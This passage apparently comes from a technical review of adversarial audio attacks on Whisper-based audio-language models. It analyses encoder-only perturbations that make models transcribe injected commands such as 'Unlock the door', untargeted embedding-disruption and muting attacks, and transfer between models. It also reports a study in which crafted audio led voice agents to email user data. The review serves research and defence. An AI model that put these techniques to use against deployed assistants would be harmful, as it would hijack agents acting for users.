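| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |

Each figure is based on 1,000 recordings, so its standard error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. This accounts only for variation in the choice of recordings. The results for each sentence come from one perturbation made from one synthetic voice, so the table can't show how much they would change if the researchers repeated the optimisation, or what the result would be for a fourth sentence. The gap of nearly 20 points between "Hey Qwen" and "Unlock the door" suggests that the choice of sentence matters a good deal.

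"Hey Qwen" did worst even though Ziv and colleagues relaxed its criterion to accept spellings such as "Quinn". They attribute its low score on Speech Commands to the one-second clips and the narrow range of sounds in them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for "I will delete your data", which takes longer to say but did better on Speech Commands than on any other dataset.

Padding might explain some of this. Ziv and colleagues give no length for δ. If δ continues after the one-second word, most of it falls on silence, where it has no speech to override. Attacking with noise alone is much easier. Sadasivan and colleagues, who had gradients through all of Qwen2-Audio, optimised noises of two and four seconds and gave them to the model with no speech and no written prompt. The model produced "Hey Qwen" and two longer commands exactly in all ten samples under every setting,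 even with the amplitude capped at 0.01.

For the random-noise column, Ziv and colleagues drew five noises uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02, which gives a root-mean-square amplitude of about 0.0115. An optimised perturbation can sit at the cap in almost every sample, which would bring its root-mean-square amplitude close to 0.02 and give it up to three times the power. The random noise therefore has the same cap but may have less energy. A more demanding control would be the synthetic command itself, turned down until its loudest sample reached 0.02. This would show how much a faint but ordinary voice could achieve, but Ziv and colleagues don't report such a control.

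Universal attacks on Qwen2-Audio already existed. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, published earlier in 2025, describes a fixed segment of audio that an attacker plays before the user's recording. The segment makes Qwen2-Audio or Granite-Speech (another audio-language model) produce no output or perform a different task, and one variant works only on speakers of a particular gender or language. Ziv and colleagues add a perturbation that overlays the speech, makes the model produce a chosen sentence and requires gradients only from the encoder.

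### Which encoder supplied the gradients

The argument that the attack is realistic depends on the encoder being public. Ziv and colleagues say Qwen2-Audio uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3, but Qwen2-Audio's encoder was only initialized from large-v3, and the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* lists its weights as trainable. The gradients could therefore have come from either the encoder OpenAI released or the one inside Qwen2-Audio.

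Ziv and colleagues don't specify whether they used Qwen2-Audio's own encoder or the public Whisper encoder. Qwen2-Audio's seems more likely, because they present the encoder as part of the model under attack. They also never mention transferring a perturbation from one set of weights to another, which would have been a separate finding. The number of vectors in the embedding would settle the question, since Qwen2-Audio's encoder produces 750 and public Whisper's produces 1,500, but they refer to that number only by a letter.

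If the attacks used Qwen2-Audio's own encoder, the reported success rates apply to an attacker who has the vendor's exact weights. An attacker with only the public Whisper weights would probably do worse, because fine-tuning moved Qwen2-Audio's encoder away from them.

### From transcript to action

Exact transcription is a strict standard in one respect, since "please unlock the door" would count as a failure. But it measures only which words the model recognised. The model wasn't connected to a door, and Ziv and colleagues don't report how it responded to the commands when it wasn't transcribing.

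Sadasivan and colleagues, who also used the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" as a target, acknowledge that their test leaves out the dedicated wake-word detectors of real devices and password checks before a payment. If a separate detector decides when the assistant starts listening, a perturbation made using Whisper would have to get past that detector first.

"I will delete your data" is an odd target for this kind of attack. Ziv and colleagues list it under assistant manipulation, which suggests that the assistant is meant to make the threat. But imitating a sentence's embedding controls the model's spoken input, so in a conversation the model would process these words as the user's. To make the assistant say them, the attacker could imitate the embedding of a request such as "repeat after me", or optimise the perturbation to produce that response, which requires gradients through the language model.

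The same reasoning limits what the experiment shows about safety training. A model that refuses a spoken request would also refuse a perfect imitation of it, so imitation alone doesn't get an attacker past a refusal. Ziv and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms in or after the language model are insufficient against attacks on the encoder, but a model wouldn't refuse to transcribe "Unlock the door" in the first place. A narrower conclusion does hold. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers no protection when an attacker imitates a command it should normally obey. Requiring a spoken confirmation or a PIN might help, although an attacker could try to imitate a "yes" as well.

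Chen and colleagues tested an attack with access to the whole model, measuring the text it produced separately from the behaviour. They optimised audio against 13 audio-language models to produce chosen responses, then tested it with user instructions they had not used in the optimisation. For five kinds of misbehaviour that involved no tools, the target text appeared in 89% to 95% of trials on average. Three language models acting as judges found the intended misbehaviour in 84% to 94%. The small difference shows that a model can produce the target text without the intended misbehaviour. Two of the models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, tended more than the others to correct injected falsehoods in what they generated next.

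For tool use, Chen and colleagues required the model to call the tool, write the call in valid syntax and have it run with the correct arguments. They also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take unauthorised actions, including emailing a user's information to someone else. So audio can make an agent act, at least when the attacker has the full weights of the model or of a closely related one. Whether an attacker could do this with the encoder alone remains untested.

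### The savings in time and memory

At the speeds Ziv and colleagues measured, running all 30,000 iterations through the encoder alone would take about an hour, compared with 3.75 hours for an end-to-end attack that also computes gradients through the language model. The encoder-only attack's peak graphics memory was 7.81 gigabytes, compared with 15.51 for the end-to-end attack.

The encoder-only attack took 27% as long as the end-to-end one, a smaller saving than parameter counts alone would suggest. *Qwen-Audio* reports 640 million parameters for the earlier model's encoder. If Qwen2-Audio's encoder is about the same size, it makes up roughly 8% of that model's 8.2 billion parameters. One reason the saving is smaller is that most of the encoder works on 1,500 vectors per recording, while the language model receives only half as many after pooling.

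The timings also suggest that the optimisation was shorter than "30,000 iterations" implies. Ziv and colleagues combined the gradients from 64 recordings before each update to δ. If an iteration meant one update, then at their 8.2 iterations per second, one graphics card would have had to run about 525 recordings per second forward and backward through the encoder, which is implausible. An iteration more likely meant one recording, in which case the run made about 470 updates.

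The comparison with the end-to-end attack covers only computing resources. Ziv and colleagues stopped both methods after 1,000 iterations and report no success rate for the end-to-end one, so it is unclear what an attacker gives up by ignoring the language model. The end-to-end attack trains directly on the words of the target transcript and can ignore embedding errors that don't affect them. It might need fewer iterations or succeed with a fainter perturbation, but it might also overfit to the training recordings.

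### Loudness and playback

Ziv and colleagues describe the perturbation as imperceptible but report neither a signal-to-noise ratio nor a listening test. Their evidence is a set of spectrograms in which the clean and perturbed recordings look almost the same.

The cap of 0.02 allows a fairly loud perturbation. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.06 and a perturbation that reaches the cap in every sample, the signal-to-noise ratio is

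$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.06}{0.02}\approx 9.5\ \text{decibels}$$

The perturbation then has a third of the speech's amplitude, or a ninth of its power. That is much louder than anything in *TransferBreaker*, whose lowest signal-to-noise ratio was 17 decibels. The actual ratio depends on how loud the recordings were and how many samples reached the cap. If the optimised samples were spread as evenly as the random noise, the ratio would be 14.3 decibels. Both figures are averages over the recording, and the noise would stand out more in the pauses.

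Chen and colleagues addressed audibility more carefully. They shaped their perturbations to resemble room echo, because people are used to hearing it in recordings, and they measured signal-to-noise ratio along with standard estimates of intelligibility and sound quality.

Loudness also matters if the attacker has to play the perturbation through a loudspeaker. Ziv and colleagues open with the danger of crafted audio in the physical environment, but they added δ to the recordings digitally and report no playback test. Sadasivan and colleagues played their noise from a laptop and recorded it on a phone. Noise optimised without allowing for distortion never produced the target sentence. When they masked random frequency bands and added random noise during optimisation, the success rate reached 100%, with the amplitude capped at 0.1, five times the cap Ziv and colleagues used. Success would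 be harder to achieve if the perturbation also had to cover another person's speech.

### Why the adapter should matter less

Ziv and colleagues argue that their attack endangers any audio-language model built on the same encoder. They attacked only one such model, so they have not measured transfer between models. There is still reason to expect imitation to transfer better than other attacks.

Let g be the adapter, and let e be whatever error remains after the optimisation, so that E(x + δ) = E(t) + e. For a small error,

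$$g\big(E(t)+e\big)\approx g\big(E(t)\big)+J_g\,e$$

where J_g is the adapter's Jacobian at E(t). The first term on the right is the adapter's output for an ordinary recording of the command. Developers train adapters on ordinary speech so that the language model can make sense of exactly such outputs. The first term should therefore convey the command in any competent model with this encoder, whatever its adapter looks like. Differences between adapters matter mainly through the second term, which shrinks as the imitation improves.

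An attacker who optimises through a complete model, without targeting the embedding of a chosen sentence, may arrive at an embedding that no natural recording would produce. That embedding may yield the command only because of how that model's adapter happens to process it, and nothing in a second adapter's training would make it process the embedding the same way.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that perturbations of the input could transfer between image classifiers, but that perturbations of a classifier's internal representations showed little or no transfer. This is only a loose parallel because those classifiers did not share an encoder. Their representations may have differed in ways that those of two models with the same frozen Whisper encoder would not.

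The argument is weakest in assuming that the error e is small. If the frames of the two embeddings have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of c, the error is √(2(1 − c)) times as long as the target frame. A loss (1 − c) of 0.01 in a frame leaves an error 14% as long as the target, and a loss of 0.1 leaves one 45% as long. Ziv and colleagues don't report the loss their perturbations reached. With an error of 45%, the approximation above may no longer hold, and the result would again depend largely on the adapter.

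However, the attacker did not use Qwen2-Audio's adapter or language model during the optimisation, so the error was not tailored to them. The success rates on Qwen2-Audio are therefore one test of the attack on components the attacker had not seen. The test is less independent if the encoder's weights came from Qwen2-Audio, because the Qwen team may have trained them together with the adapter and language model.

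Different connecting networks have not been much of an obstacle to transferring attacks between vision-language models. *Robust CLIP* (2024) tested OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which can use the same image encoder but have different language models and connecting networks. Adversarial images made on either model also spoiled the other's captions. However, spoiling a caption is easier than producing a chosen one, and the experiment didn't compare imitation with other methods. Zhang and colleagues tried their perturbations on four audio-language models, but they also aimed to disrupt the output rather than produce a chosen sentence.

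A direct test would use two audio-language models with the same frozen encoder but different adapters. Researchers would make one perturbation by imitating the embedding of a chosen sentence and another by optimising through the whole first model, then try both on the second. If the argument is right, the first perturbation should lose less of its success when moved to the second model. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test, a replication of the attack by Ziv and colleagues, or a direct follow-up to it.

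## Perturbations that push the embedding away from clean speech

An attacker who only wants the model to fail can alter the recording so that its embedding no longer resembles the original. This doesn't require a target sentence or knowledge of what the speaker said, what the user will ask or which language model will answer.

### The objective

The attacker uses the per-frame cosine similarity again, but compares the perturbed recording with the clean one and makes the similarity as low as possible:

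$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{E_i(x+\delta)\cdot E_i(x)}{\lVert E_i(x+\delta)\rVert_2\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here E_i is the i-th frame of the embedding. A similarity of 0.5 means that the perturbation has turned a frame by 60 degrees.

The attack can't start from δ = 0. The two embeddings are then identical, the similarity is at its maximum of 1, and the gradient is zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attacker starts from faint random noise or some other sound instead. For a small δ,

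$$1-\cos\theta_i\approx\frac{\lVert P_iJ_i\,\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2^2}$$

where θ_i is the angle through which frame i turns, J_i is the Jacobian of that frame, and P_i removes the part of the change that only lengthens or shortens the frame. Doubling a faint perturbation therefore roughly quadruples its effect. For a given amount of energy, the best faint perturbation lies along the direction in which the encoder is most sensitive. That direction depends on the encoder and the recording but not on the question, so one perturbation can spoil the answers to many questions. In exchange, the attacker gives up control over what the model answers instead.

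A good imitation of a target recording's embedding should work with any competent adapter, but this argument doesn't apply to an embedding that has merely moved away from the clean one. Such an embedding may not resemble that of any natural recording, and an adapter could amplify the change or discard it.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, give a condition under which a linear adapter can't discard it. If the encoder's output changes by ΔZ and the adapter multiplies each frame by a matrix W, then

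$$\lVert \Delta Z\,W\rVert_F\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert \Delta Z\rVert_F$$

where the F denotes the square root of the summed squares of all entries and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A frame that turns by 60 degrees moves by at least 87% of its original length, so if σ_min is 0.1, the adapter's output for that frame changes by at least 8.7% of that length. But the bound is empty when σ_min is zero, as it is for any adapter that averages neighbouring frames. And even a positive bound guarantees only that the language model's input changes. The answer may stay the same.

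### Earlier attacks on speech and image encoders

Attacks that push the embedding away from clean speech are older than audio-language models. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning*, attacked HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two encoders that learn from unlabelled speech. They used SUPERB, a benchmark in which one frozen encoder serves many tasks, each with its own small network on top. The attacker could compute gradients through the encoder but didn't know the task or the network. The attack maximised the Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed embeddings, averaged over the encoder's layers, rather than minimising their cosine similarity.

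The attack lowered performance on all nine tasks tested. On recordings that the wav2vec 2.0 system had handled perfectly, word error rate rose from 0 to 19.2%, and accuracy at recognising the speaker's intent fell from 100% to 55.7%. Gaussian noise of similar strength raised the word error rate to only 0.48%. Perturbations made using HuBERT raised it to 5.54%, so a little of the effect carried over to a different encoder.

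Wu and colleagues also measured how far the embeddings moved, as a fraction of their original length. The attack made on wav2vec 2.0 itself moved them by 81%, the attack made on HuBERT by 58%, and Gaussian noise by 30%. The word error rates follow the same order but not the same proportions. Noise moved the embeddings more than a third as far as the best attack but did about a fortieth of the damage. Much of the change in an embedding evidently doesn't affect the output of the network that uses it, which is a reason not to treat embedding distance as a measure of harm.

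They backed their claim that the perturbations were imperceptible with a listening test, which most papers in this field don't include. Five listeners each judged 36 pairs of recordings, deciding which of the two matched a reference. They were right in 106 of 180 judgements (58.89%). Guessing would give 90 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the judgements were independent, so the listeners probably heard a difference in some of the pairs.

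*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) describes a similar attack on wav2vec 2.0 that uses the squared distance as the loss. The cosine version, later used on audio-video models, came from work on images.

Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP, an image encoder that many vision-language models share, without using the rest of any model. Changing pixel values by at most 4/255 of their range cut the average captioning score of three models on the COCO dataset by 94.5%. Question-answering accuracy fell less, by 75.7% on one dataset and 45.2% on another. They suggest that models rely more on the text when answering questions, and their attention measurements are consistent with this. An audio-language model might likewise still be able to answer questions about a perturbed recording when the wording of the question reveals much of the answer.

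They also compared losses on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the same limit, its captioning score fell from 115.5 to 39.6 with Euclidean distance as the loss and to 7.1 with cosine similarity. They attribute this to Euclidean distance letting the attack concentrate its change in a few dimensions to which the adapter may be insensitive. Cosine similarity did better in almost every comparison they made, but a third loss, Kullback-Leibler divergence, did more damage on one of the question-answering datasets.

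Perturbations transferred between versions of CLIP mostly in one direction. Mei and colleagues included FARE, a version that *Robust CLIP* introduced and that was fine-tuned on adversarial images. Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP lowered the captioning score of LLaVA with FARE only from 102.4 to 100.4. Perturbations made on FARE cut the score of LLaVA with ordinary CLIP from 115.5 to 38.7. An attack on one encoder therefore may not transfer to another that was fine-tuned from it, although FARE is an unusual case because it was fine-tuned specifically to resist attacks.

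### Six objectives against audio-video models

In January 2026, Hussain and colleagues adapted the cosine objective to models that answer questions about videos with sound. They perturbed only the sound, using universal perturbations that last ten seconds and repeat if the recording is longer. They started each perturbation from a recording of bells ringing and then optimised it.

They compared six objectives:

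- lowering the probability of the correct answer
- lowering the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed audio embeddings
- reducing the attention that the language model pays to the video
- increasing the attention it pays to the audio
- making its attention patterns random
- lowering the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed hidden states, the vectors inside each of its layers

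A seventh attack added up all six losses with equal weights. Only the embedding objective does without the language model.

The main target was VideoLLaMA2, and the other two models were Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. The researchers trained most of the perturbations on AVQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. Music-AVQA has short-answer questions about musical performances. For AVSD, the models described people's activities at home, and another language model judged each description correct or incorrect. The table gives attack success rates on VideoLLaMA2, counting only cases that the model got right before the attack.

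| Objective, trained on AVQA | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer less likely | 10.27% | 10.74% | 50.43% |
| Audio embedding away from clean | 89.12% | 12.92% | 57.03% |
| Less attention to video | 18.72% | 7.94% | 49.34% |
| More attention to audio | 56.21% | 9.81% | 43.85% |
| Random attention | 17.24% | 9.81% | 45.67% |
| Hidden states away from clean | 15.13% | 10.28% | 41.53% |
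| All six | 96.03% | 13.80% | 59.48% |

The embedding objective lowered the model's accuracy on AVQA from 95.6% to 11.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the perturbation probably did more than hide the sound. It seems to have steered the model towards wrong answers, or towards output that the scoring counted as wrong. The model's confidence also stayed high, averaging 0.80 on wrong answers compared with 0.93 on clean sound.

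The AVSD column is harder to interpret. Even the least effective objective changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 41.53% of cases, so much of the 57.03% may come from adding any loud sound, or from small changes in wording that affected the judge's verdict. Hussain and colleagues report no control with random noise or the original bells, which would have distinguished these explanations.

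The perturbations were universal only within one kind of sound. Those trained with the embedding objective on AVQA succeeded on 12.92% of Music-AVQA cases. Those trained on Music-AVQA succeeded on 89.07% of cases there and 2.30% on AVQA. The imitation attack by Ziv and colleagues generalised better, but it used the same target for every recording and was tested only on speech.

### An encoder that isn't Whisper

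VideoLLaMA2 uses BEATs, the general-purpose sound encoder that SALMONN pairs with Whisper, rather than Whisper itself. Cheng, Leng and colleagues (2024) state in *VideoLLaMA 2* that its audio encoder is a fine-tuned version of BEATs, which they trained further as part of the model. The 89.12% shows that this kind of attack can work on a transformer that encodes spectrograms, but it is evidence about Whisper only by analogy and doesn't measure how sensitive Whisper's encoder is.

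The attack also required gradients through VideoLLaMA2's adapter as well as the encoder. The main description of the objective mentions only the encoder, but the formula in the appendix compares the embeddings after the projection layer, which is the adapter. Access to the adapter removes one of the main difficulties of encoder-only attacks, because the optimisation can avoid changes that the adapter would discard.

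VideoLLaMA2's high accuracy on clean sound may be partly because it was trained on the data. Cheng and colleagues list AVQA, Music-AVQA and AVSD among its training datasets.

### How large the advantage is

The gap between 89.12% for the embedding objective and 10.27% for the likelihood objective depends heavily on the training settings. The likelihood objective reached 10.27% after 300,000 steps on 2,000 clips, 87.00% after 372,000 steps on 1,000 clips, and 93.15% after 500,000 steps on 10,000 clips. More steps don't fully explain the difference, since it reached 64.07% after only 200,000 steps on 1,000 clips.

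Results for the embedding objective varied as well. Hussain and colleagues also ran it until the loss stopped improving, with amplitude caps of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The success rates were 49.2%, 51.89% and 73.51%, all well below the 89.12% in the main comparison, which stopped after 150 passes through the data. They found that success was sensitive to the random initialisation and fixed the random seeds, so the table doesn't show how much a repeat run would differ. Attacking the embedding may therefore not be inherently nine times as effective as attacking the answer, but it can match the likelihood objective's better runs without requiring any correct answers, which is more useful to an attacker.

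A comparison between layers of the language model supports the same conclusion, since the attack worked better close to where the audio enters. When the researchers applied the hidden-state objective only to the first 10 of the 28 layers, its success rate was 32.85%, compared with 15.13% for all layers together and 2.62% for the last 10 alone.

### Loudness and the effect on Whisper

Hussain and colleagues describe the perceptual distortion as low. Their amplitude caps run from 0.3 to 1.0, or 15 to 50 times the cap that Ziv and colleagues used, and a cap of 1.0 is no limit at all within the audio format. They measured the result with the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, which first finds the part of the perturbed recording that is simply a louder or quieter copy of the clean one:

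$$s=\frac{\langle\hat{x},x\rangle}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}\,x,\qquad \text{ratio}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\hat{x}-s\rVert_2^2}$$

Here x is the clean recording and x̂ is the perturbed one, both shifted to average zero. For the embedding objective, the ratio was −1.77 decibels, so the added sound had about 1.5 times the power of the original. Relative to the speech, that is about 15,000 times the power of the 40-decibel perturbations that Olivier and Raj used to disrupt Whisper.

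The evidence for low distortion is mostly LPIPS, a measure of image similarity that compares the features an image-recognition network extracts from two images. The researchers computed it on spectrograms and got 0.08 for the embedding objective. It is doubtful whether such a score predicts what people hear, and they report no listening test. A listener would almost certainly notice a perturbation more powerful than the recording itself.

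The embedding perturbation's success on AVQA seems to have come mostly from its shape rather than its loudness. The perturbation that reduced attention to video was nearly as loud, at −1.02 decibels, but succeeded on only 18.72% of cases. The likelihood perturbation was far louder, at −11.48 decibels, but succeeded on only 10.27%. Both are imperfect controls because each was optimised for something else.

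Hussain and colleagues also added the perturbations made on VideoLLaMA2 to LibriSpeech recordings and had Whisper large-v2 transcribe the perturbed recordings. The last column gives the rise in word error rate in percentage points.

| Objective | Scale-invariant ratio | LPIPS | Attack success on Whisper | Rise in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer less likely | −11.48 dB | 0.22 | 98.20% | 97.2 |
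| Audio embedding away from clean | −1.77 dB | 0.08 | 97.38% | 95.9 |
| Less attention to video | −1.02 dB | 0.07 | 17.99% | 10.0 |
| More attention to audio | 0.33 dB | 0.06 | 9.25% | 4.7 |
| Random attention | 0.05 dB | 0.06 | 11.29% | 6.2 |
| Hidden states away from clean | 0.56 dB | 0.06 | 7.37% | 3.6 |
| All six | −6.23 dB | 0.14 | 66.88% | 49.1 |

They conclude that Whisper responds mainly to the size of the distortion. Perturbations with more distortion generally did more damage, and the four with an LPIPS of 0.07 or less did little. But size can't be the only factor. The combined perturbation was much louder than the embedding perturbation but did about half as much damage, and the one that reduced attention to video was only slightly quieter than the embedding perturbation but did about a tenth as much.

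The embedding perturbation may have partly transferred from BEATs to Whisper, or it may simply have happened to put its energy in the frequencies that carry speech and drowned out the words. Testing noise with the same spectrum and loudness but a random waveform would help distinguish the two explanations. Without that control, a failure rate of 97.38% doesn't establish adversarial transfer to Whisper. It also doesn't show whether perturbations too faint to notice would cause failures.

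### Limited transfer between models

Hussain and colleagues report that perturbations do not transfer effectively for the three audio-video models. They tested answers using the likelihood objective in the weak configuration. Rows show the model they used to make the perturbation, and columns show the model they attacked.

| Made on | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 10.27% | 4.61% | 3.62% |
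| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.97% | 5.10% | 1.12% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.80% | 3.80% | 4.40% |

These attacks succeed on only 4% to 10% of cases on their own source models, so they have little success to transfer. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 succeeded on 4.61% of cases, and the one made on Qwen2.5-Omni itself succeeded on 5.10%. If each figure comes from about 2,000 questions, as in the main experiment, its standard error is around half a percentage point, so the two results are indistinguishable. A fair test would have used the perturbations that succeeded on 89% or 96% of cases, but the researchers don't report how the Qwen models answered under those.

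For the embedding objective, the paper reports only cosine similarities, where a lower value means a larger change. The table keeps the paper's layout. PANN is a convolutional network for recognising sounds.

| Encoder | VideoLLaMA2 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PANN | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

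The accompanying text reads this table inconsistently. It reports that the perturbation made on VideoLLaMA2 gave similarities of 0.75 on Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.70 on Qwen3-Omni, which come from the first row, and 0.62 on PANN, which comes from the first column. The rows are more likely to be the encoders under attack and the columns the sources of the perturbations, because the researchers used PANN only as an encoder to test on. If so, the similarities for VideoLLaMA2's perturbation are 0.77 on Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.96 on Qwen3-Omni.

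If the columns are the sources, the perturbation made on Qwen3-Omni changed its own encoder's output less (0.93) than that of any other encoder (0.70 to 0.75). If the rows are the sources, Qwen3-Omni's perturbation hardly affected any encoder, including its own. Either way, only VideoLLaMA2's perturbation was clearly more effective on its own encoder than on the others. The Qwen2.5-Omni perturbation affected VideoLLaMA2's encoder about as much as its own.

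Similarities from different encoders aren't directly comparable. Some encoders give all recordings fairly similar embeddings, so a similarity of 0.93 could reflect a large change in one encoder and a trivial change in another. The similarity between two unrelated clean recordings would give a scale for each encoder, but Hussain and colleagues don't report it.

The choice of models also limits what the test can show about Whisper. The researchers call both Qwen encoders "Whisper-style", but only Qwen2.5-Omni's descends from Whisper. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Omni's from scratch. No two of the three models share an encoder, so even a reliable finding that perturbations don't transfer between them would not show whether a perturbation made on public Whisper works on models built around it.

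The experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues are closer to that situation, because their attackers had the target's encoder but no access to what came after it. Both found serious damage from perturbations far smaller than those in the audio-video experiments, though neither tested Whisper. The audio-video experiments do show that sound alone can override an intact picture. One fixed, clearly audible perturbation, made without using any correct answers, caused VideoLLaMA2 to fail on about nine in ten of the AVQA questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

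## Transfer between Whisper models and their fine-tuned descendants

An attacker who can't get a product's encoder may still have a related model, such as another size of Whisper or the public model that the vendor fine-tuned. Whether that model is a good enough substitute depends on transfer, which is the success of a perturbation on a model other than the one it was made on. Published results within the Whisper family range from no transfer to nearly complete transfer. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the attack tries to achieve and whether that goal also applies to a different model.

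### Full access at every size

The earliest attacks on Whisper didn't test transfer. In 2022, Olivier and Raj attacked nine Whisper models, four English-only and five multilingual, using gradients through each full model. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, the word error rate ranged from 45.3% for the large model to 103% for the multilingual tiny one. They also tried to make each model transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com" instead of the actual speech. Using only 17 recordings, they succeeded on 82.4% for the large model and 52.9% for the multilingual small one. The large model needed a louder perturbation, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.6 decibels compared with 41.3 for the English-only tiny model.

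A third attack made Whisper medium detect the wrong language. It used one 30-second perturbation at about 40 decibels, optimised on 70 sentences to make the model identify all speech as Serbian. The perturbation reportedly raised word error rates by 20% to 40%.

Olivier and Raj tested each perturbation on the model they had used to make it. Their results show that every size of Whisper has weaknesses, but different sizes may not share them. All three attacks also worked through the decoder, which audio-language models leave out.

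### A segment that silences Whisper

Whisper's decoder stops writing when it chooses a special end-of-text token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that would make the decoder choose this token first, so that the transcript would be empty. They placed the same segment a before every recording x_j and solved

$$\max_{a}\ \prod_j P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x_j\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert a\rVert_\infty\le 0.02$$

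where ⊕ joins two sounds end to end and y₁ is the first token of the transcript. The segment lasts 0.64 seconds, which is 10,240 samples, or about 32 of the encoder's 1,500 vectors.

The researchers optimised a separate segment for each of eight Whisper models. On LibriSpeech recordings not used in the optimisation, the segments silenced the model in 97.8% of cases for medium, the lowest rate, and 99.7% for English-only tiny, the highest. A random segment never silenced a model. The optimised segments also worked on at least 92% of recordings from three other English datasets.

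The attacks succeeded less often when the same model translated foreign speech into English. Their success rate stayed above 94% in all four languages tested for Whisper tiny, but fell to 50.7% on German and 10.5% on French for Whisper medium. The encoder computes the same embedding for a recording whether the decoder will transcribe or translate it, so any loss caused by the change of task must arise in the decoder. But the speech was also no longer in English, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the language.

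The attack did not transfer between the Whisper models tested, no two of which share an encoder. Raina and colleagues tried segments made on Whisper tiny against base, small and medium, and segments made on medium against tiny, base and small. None of the segments stopped a model from transcribing a recording, and the transcripts were as long on average as they were without an attack.

### Why silence doesn't carry over

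Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the geometry of the decoder's vocabulary. The decoder's last layer produces a vector q, and a matrix W has one row for each token. The decoder picks the token whose row has the largest dot product with q. To make it pick the end-of-text token, an attacker needs a sound that moves q towards that token's row.

The sound that makes a model output a token such as "zoo" is the same for every model, because people say the word. The end-of-text token is never spoken, so the position of its row in W relative to the rows of ordinary words can differ considerably from model to model, and each model may need a different sound to output it.

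To test this, the researchers described each token r by its list of cosine similarities to all the tokens that begin with an English letter or a numeral, written ρ(r). They then measured how much the list differed between two models, θ_m and θ_n:

$$s(r)=\lVert \rho(r;\theta_m)-\rho(r;\theta_n)\rVert_2$$

They expected a transferable segment to exist if s for the end-of-text token was at most two standard deviations above the average for ordinary tokens. For tiny and base, ordinary tokens averaged 1.24 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the threshold was 1.94. The end-of-text token scored far higher, at 6.54.

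The other pairs support the explanation less well. For small and medium, the threshold is 3.03 + 2 × 1.57 = 6.17, and the end-of-text token scored only 3.52. By the same arithmetic, five of the six transfers the researchers tried were between models that meet the criterion, and all five failed. These failures don't refute the criterion, because a segment made on one model might fail on another even where a shared segment exists. They do mean that the criterion can't explain the zeros.

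The geometric threshold also does badly in the other direction. The English-only tiny and base models miss it by a wide margin (12.13 against 6.30), yet a single segment optimised on tiny, base and small together silenced 98.4% of recordings on tiny and 99.1% on base, though it had no effect on small. Another segment, optimised on four models, worked on tiny and medium but not on base or small. The attacker had gradients through every model that these segments fooled, so these successes are not transfer. They do show that one segment can silence two Whisper models that miss the threshold.

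The criterion also compares only the decoders' vocabularies and ignores the encoders, which process the sound first and also differ between models. Testing two models that share an encoder but have different decoders would separate the encoder's effect on transfer from the decoder's. Whisper large-v3 and large-v3-turbo, which has fewer decoder layers, might be such a pair, and comparing their encoder weights would show whether they are.

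More importantly for audio-language models, the attack's objective depends on Whisper's decoder, which they don't have. A language model has its own token for ending an answer, and nothing in its training connects that token with the sound that silences Whisper. The adversarial segment also comes before the speech without overlapping it, so a different model could still recover the words if the encoder's vectors for the speech stay mostly intact. Published measurements don't settle whether they do. An attack that imitated the embedding of a silent recording might transfer better, because every speech model has processed silence, but not Whisper's end-of-text token.

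### Rebuilding the speech from altered features

An attack made using one Whisper model's decoder can still work on models with different decoders. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) optimised audio through the whole of Whisper small, encoder and decoder, and found that it also caused errors in Whisper tiny and Whisper large.

Their method doesn't add a faint signal to the recording. It first passes the recording x through the speech encoder WavLM Large, then changes the resulting features slightly and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates speech from features:

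$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=V\big(S(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_F}{\lVert S(x)\rVert_F}\le 0.1$$

Here S is WavLM, V is the vocoder, and δ changes the features by at most 10% of their overall size. WavLM and the vocoder stay fixed. Over 50 steps, the attacker adjusts δ to make the correct transcript less likely under Whisper small. A penalty discourages jittery features and excess high-frequency energy. The process takes about ten seconds per recording.

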